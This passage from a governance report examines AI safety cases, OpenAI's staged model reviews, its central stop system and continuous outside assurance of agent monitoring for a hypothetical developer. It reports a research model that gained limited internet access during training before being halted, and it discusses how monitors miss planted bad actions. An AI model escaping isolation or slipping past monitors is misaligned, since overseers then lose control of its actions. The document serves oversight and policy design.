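| Someone closes the serious risks | 40 percent of Nimrod's risks were still open or badly controlled | Every open weakness has an owner and a date, with the worst first |
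| The answer can be no | Everyone assumed that the Nimrod was safe | D can name a model that it delayed or restricted because of a safety case |
| People can read it | Offshore cases reach 800 pages | A director can read the main argument in an hour |
| It changes with the system | Military cases described old aircraft as their designers had planned them | The case names the software versions it covers |
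| Auditors watch the work | Rail auditors checked documents | The auditor triggers an alarm and sees what staff do |

The first condition is compatible with independent assurance because writing the case and checking it are separate jobs. D's engineers should write it because they know the system, and outsiders should look for flaws in its argument. The outside check is needed because insiders wrote the misleading documents in many corporate scandals.

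### What OpenAI changed in the autumn of 2026

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in is the most detailed recent example of a developer rebuilding its controls. In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed OpenAI's work to the break-in and to early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking under OpenAI's own framework. The company had stopped some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold.

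OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Readers should therefore not yet treat the documents as safety cases in the sense those industries use.

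On 18 November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out controls for the whole life of a model. 日本時事新聞 gives a full account. A model passes through three stages, and must go through a safety review before it moves to the next:

- *Research.* The model trains and works in isolated systems without internet access. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think that training alone can yet prevent harm.
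- *Internal deployment.* Staff use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI first tests how the model behaves and how easily staff can monitor it.
- *External deployment.* The public or customers can use the model. OpenAI runs further tests, publishes a system card and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers.

The review before internal deployment matters most legally because none of the three US state laws requires a public report at that stage. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the whole process.

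The company also built a central system for stopping models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and stops output if the system itself goes down. Researchers do not have to build a stop function into each of their programs, so they cannot forget to include one.

A case from September suggests that the time before the decision matters more than the 35 seconds after it. On 20 September a research model gained limited internet access during training. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alarm three minutes later. The run stopped two and a half hours after that. At D's volume, agents would start about 135 runs in 35 seconds, but about 39,000 in the two hours and 48 minutes OpenAI took to stop this one. OpenAI could save far more time by letting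 the person who reads the alarm pause the model immediately and investigate afterwards.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how an outside test in the summer found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring.

These controls produce records that could be used to comply with the law. A written review before staff start using a model would be good evidence for two of the ten subjects in California's framework requirements: the review of safeguards and the risks of internal use. Alarms from internal monitoring belong in the confidential summaries. The times of detection, decision and halt would provide the timeline required for a European incident report.

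The connection is still mostly voluntary. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May, which predates these changes, gives no figure for monitoring coverage and no time limit for a halt, and it covers internally used models only "in some cases". If OpenAI left such details out of its legal document and its summaries, a Californian official could learn more about its controls from a newspaper than from those documents. The European AI Office is better placed because it sees the full versions. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the September case hurt anyone, so California would require an incident report only if the case met the law's test for deception.

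OpenAI's lawyers oversee updates to the governance framework, though safety and security staff can propose them. That is reasonable for a legal document, but it resembles the arrangement Haddon-Cave criticised, where the people who run a system have little to do with the document meant to show that it is safe. OpenAI could avoid the problem by adding the coverage figure and the halt time to the framework. A company may hesitate to do so because failing to meet them would then break a promise that the Attorney General can enforce.

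### The case for continuous assurance

In continuous assurance, an outside assessor receives evidence as the system runs and keeps testing whether earlier conclusions still hold. *AI assurance emerges as the operational backbone of AI governance* (Galvez, 2026) reports that speakers at a summit in Singapore argued for this approach to AI agents. One of the speakers runs a company that sells AI assurance. Their argument is strong for systems that change weekly, because a certificate issued in January gives little information about an agent that has been updated 20 times since.

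At D, the assessor could receive a copy of the job list and the monitor's logs every hour, over a connection that does not let D alter what it has already sent. The assessor's own software would compare the two. If coverage fell below 99.9 percent, the assessor's published conclusion would lapse until D explained the gap.

Daily checks work for coverage because the comparison includes every listed run. Checking detection takes more planning. D plants 1,000 actions a month, or about 33 a day, to see how many get past both safeguards. Even with the shared weakness that D found in February, the safeguards would miss an average of fewer than one a day, too few for a daily check to reveal the weakness.

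D could plant 1,000 actions every day instead. That would be only 0.3 percent of its runs, but the board's old threshold of 5 misses, which gave a false alarm about once in two years with monthly checks, would give about 15 a year with daily checks. Raising the threshold to 8 would bring false alarms back to one every two to three years. The shared weakness would then trigger an alarm within two days about 97 percent of the time, whereas it used to take up to a month. Inventing 30,000 realistic bad actions a month would be the hard part, since a monitor soon learns to recognise copies of the same few.

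The computing is expensive too. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company is not passing that cost on to customers. At 20%, monitoring would cost D $5 million a year if it spends $25 million on computing for its internal agents. A full-year outside assessor could cost several million more. D can afford this, but a rival that skips it would have lower costs. The Next Web also quotes Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, who thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine but said its future would depend partly on market pressure. A legal requirement for all large developers would remove most of D's cost disadvantage.

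Continuous access also creates risks. Thieves could target the live copy of D's logs, and the assessor could gradually end up running the control. If D's engineers relied on the assessor's alarm and neglected their own, the assessor would be partly checking its own work, and D would have outsourced its safety much as the Ministry of Defence did with the Nimrod. D should keep its own hourly comparison, and the assessor should sometimes test it by removing a few entries from a copy of the log to see whether D's engineers notice.

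Some questions will still need human judgement. The Hazards Forum participants suggested that a day on site with an experienced inspector may reveal more than a long document. It may also reveal more than a live stream of figures. D could therefore combine hourly coverage checks and daily detection tests with an unannounced visit from the assessor every three months.

The contract must also settle whom the assessor tells when a conclusion lapses. If only D is told, it can keep using the old certificate while it looks for an explanation. If the assessor tells everyone at once, a brief logging fault could frighten customers for no reason. D could ask for 24 hours to explain a gap before the assessor tells the regulator, and 72 hours before the public status changes. Neither delay should apply when an agent has acted outside its permissions.
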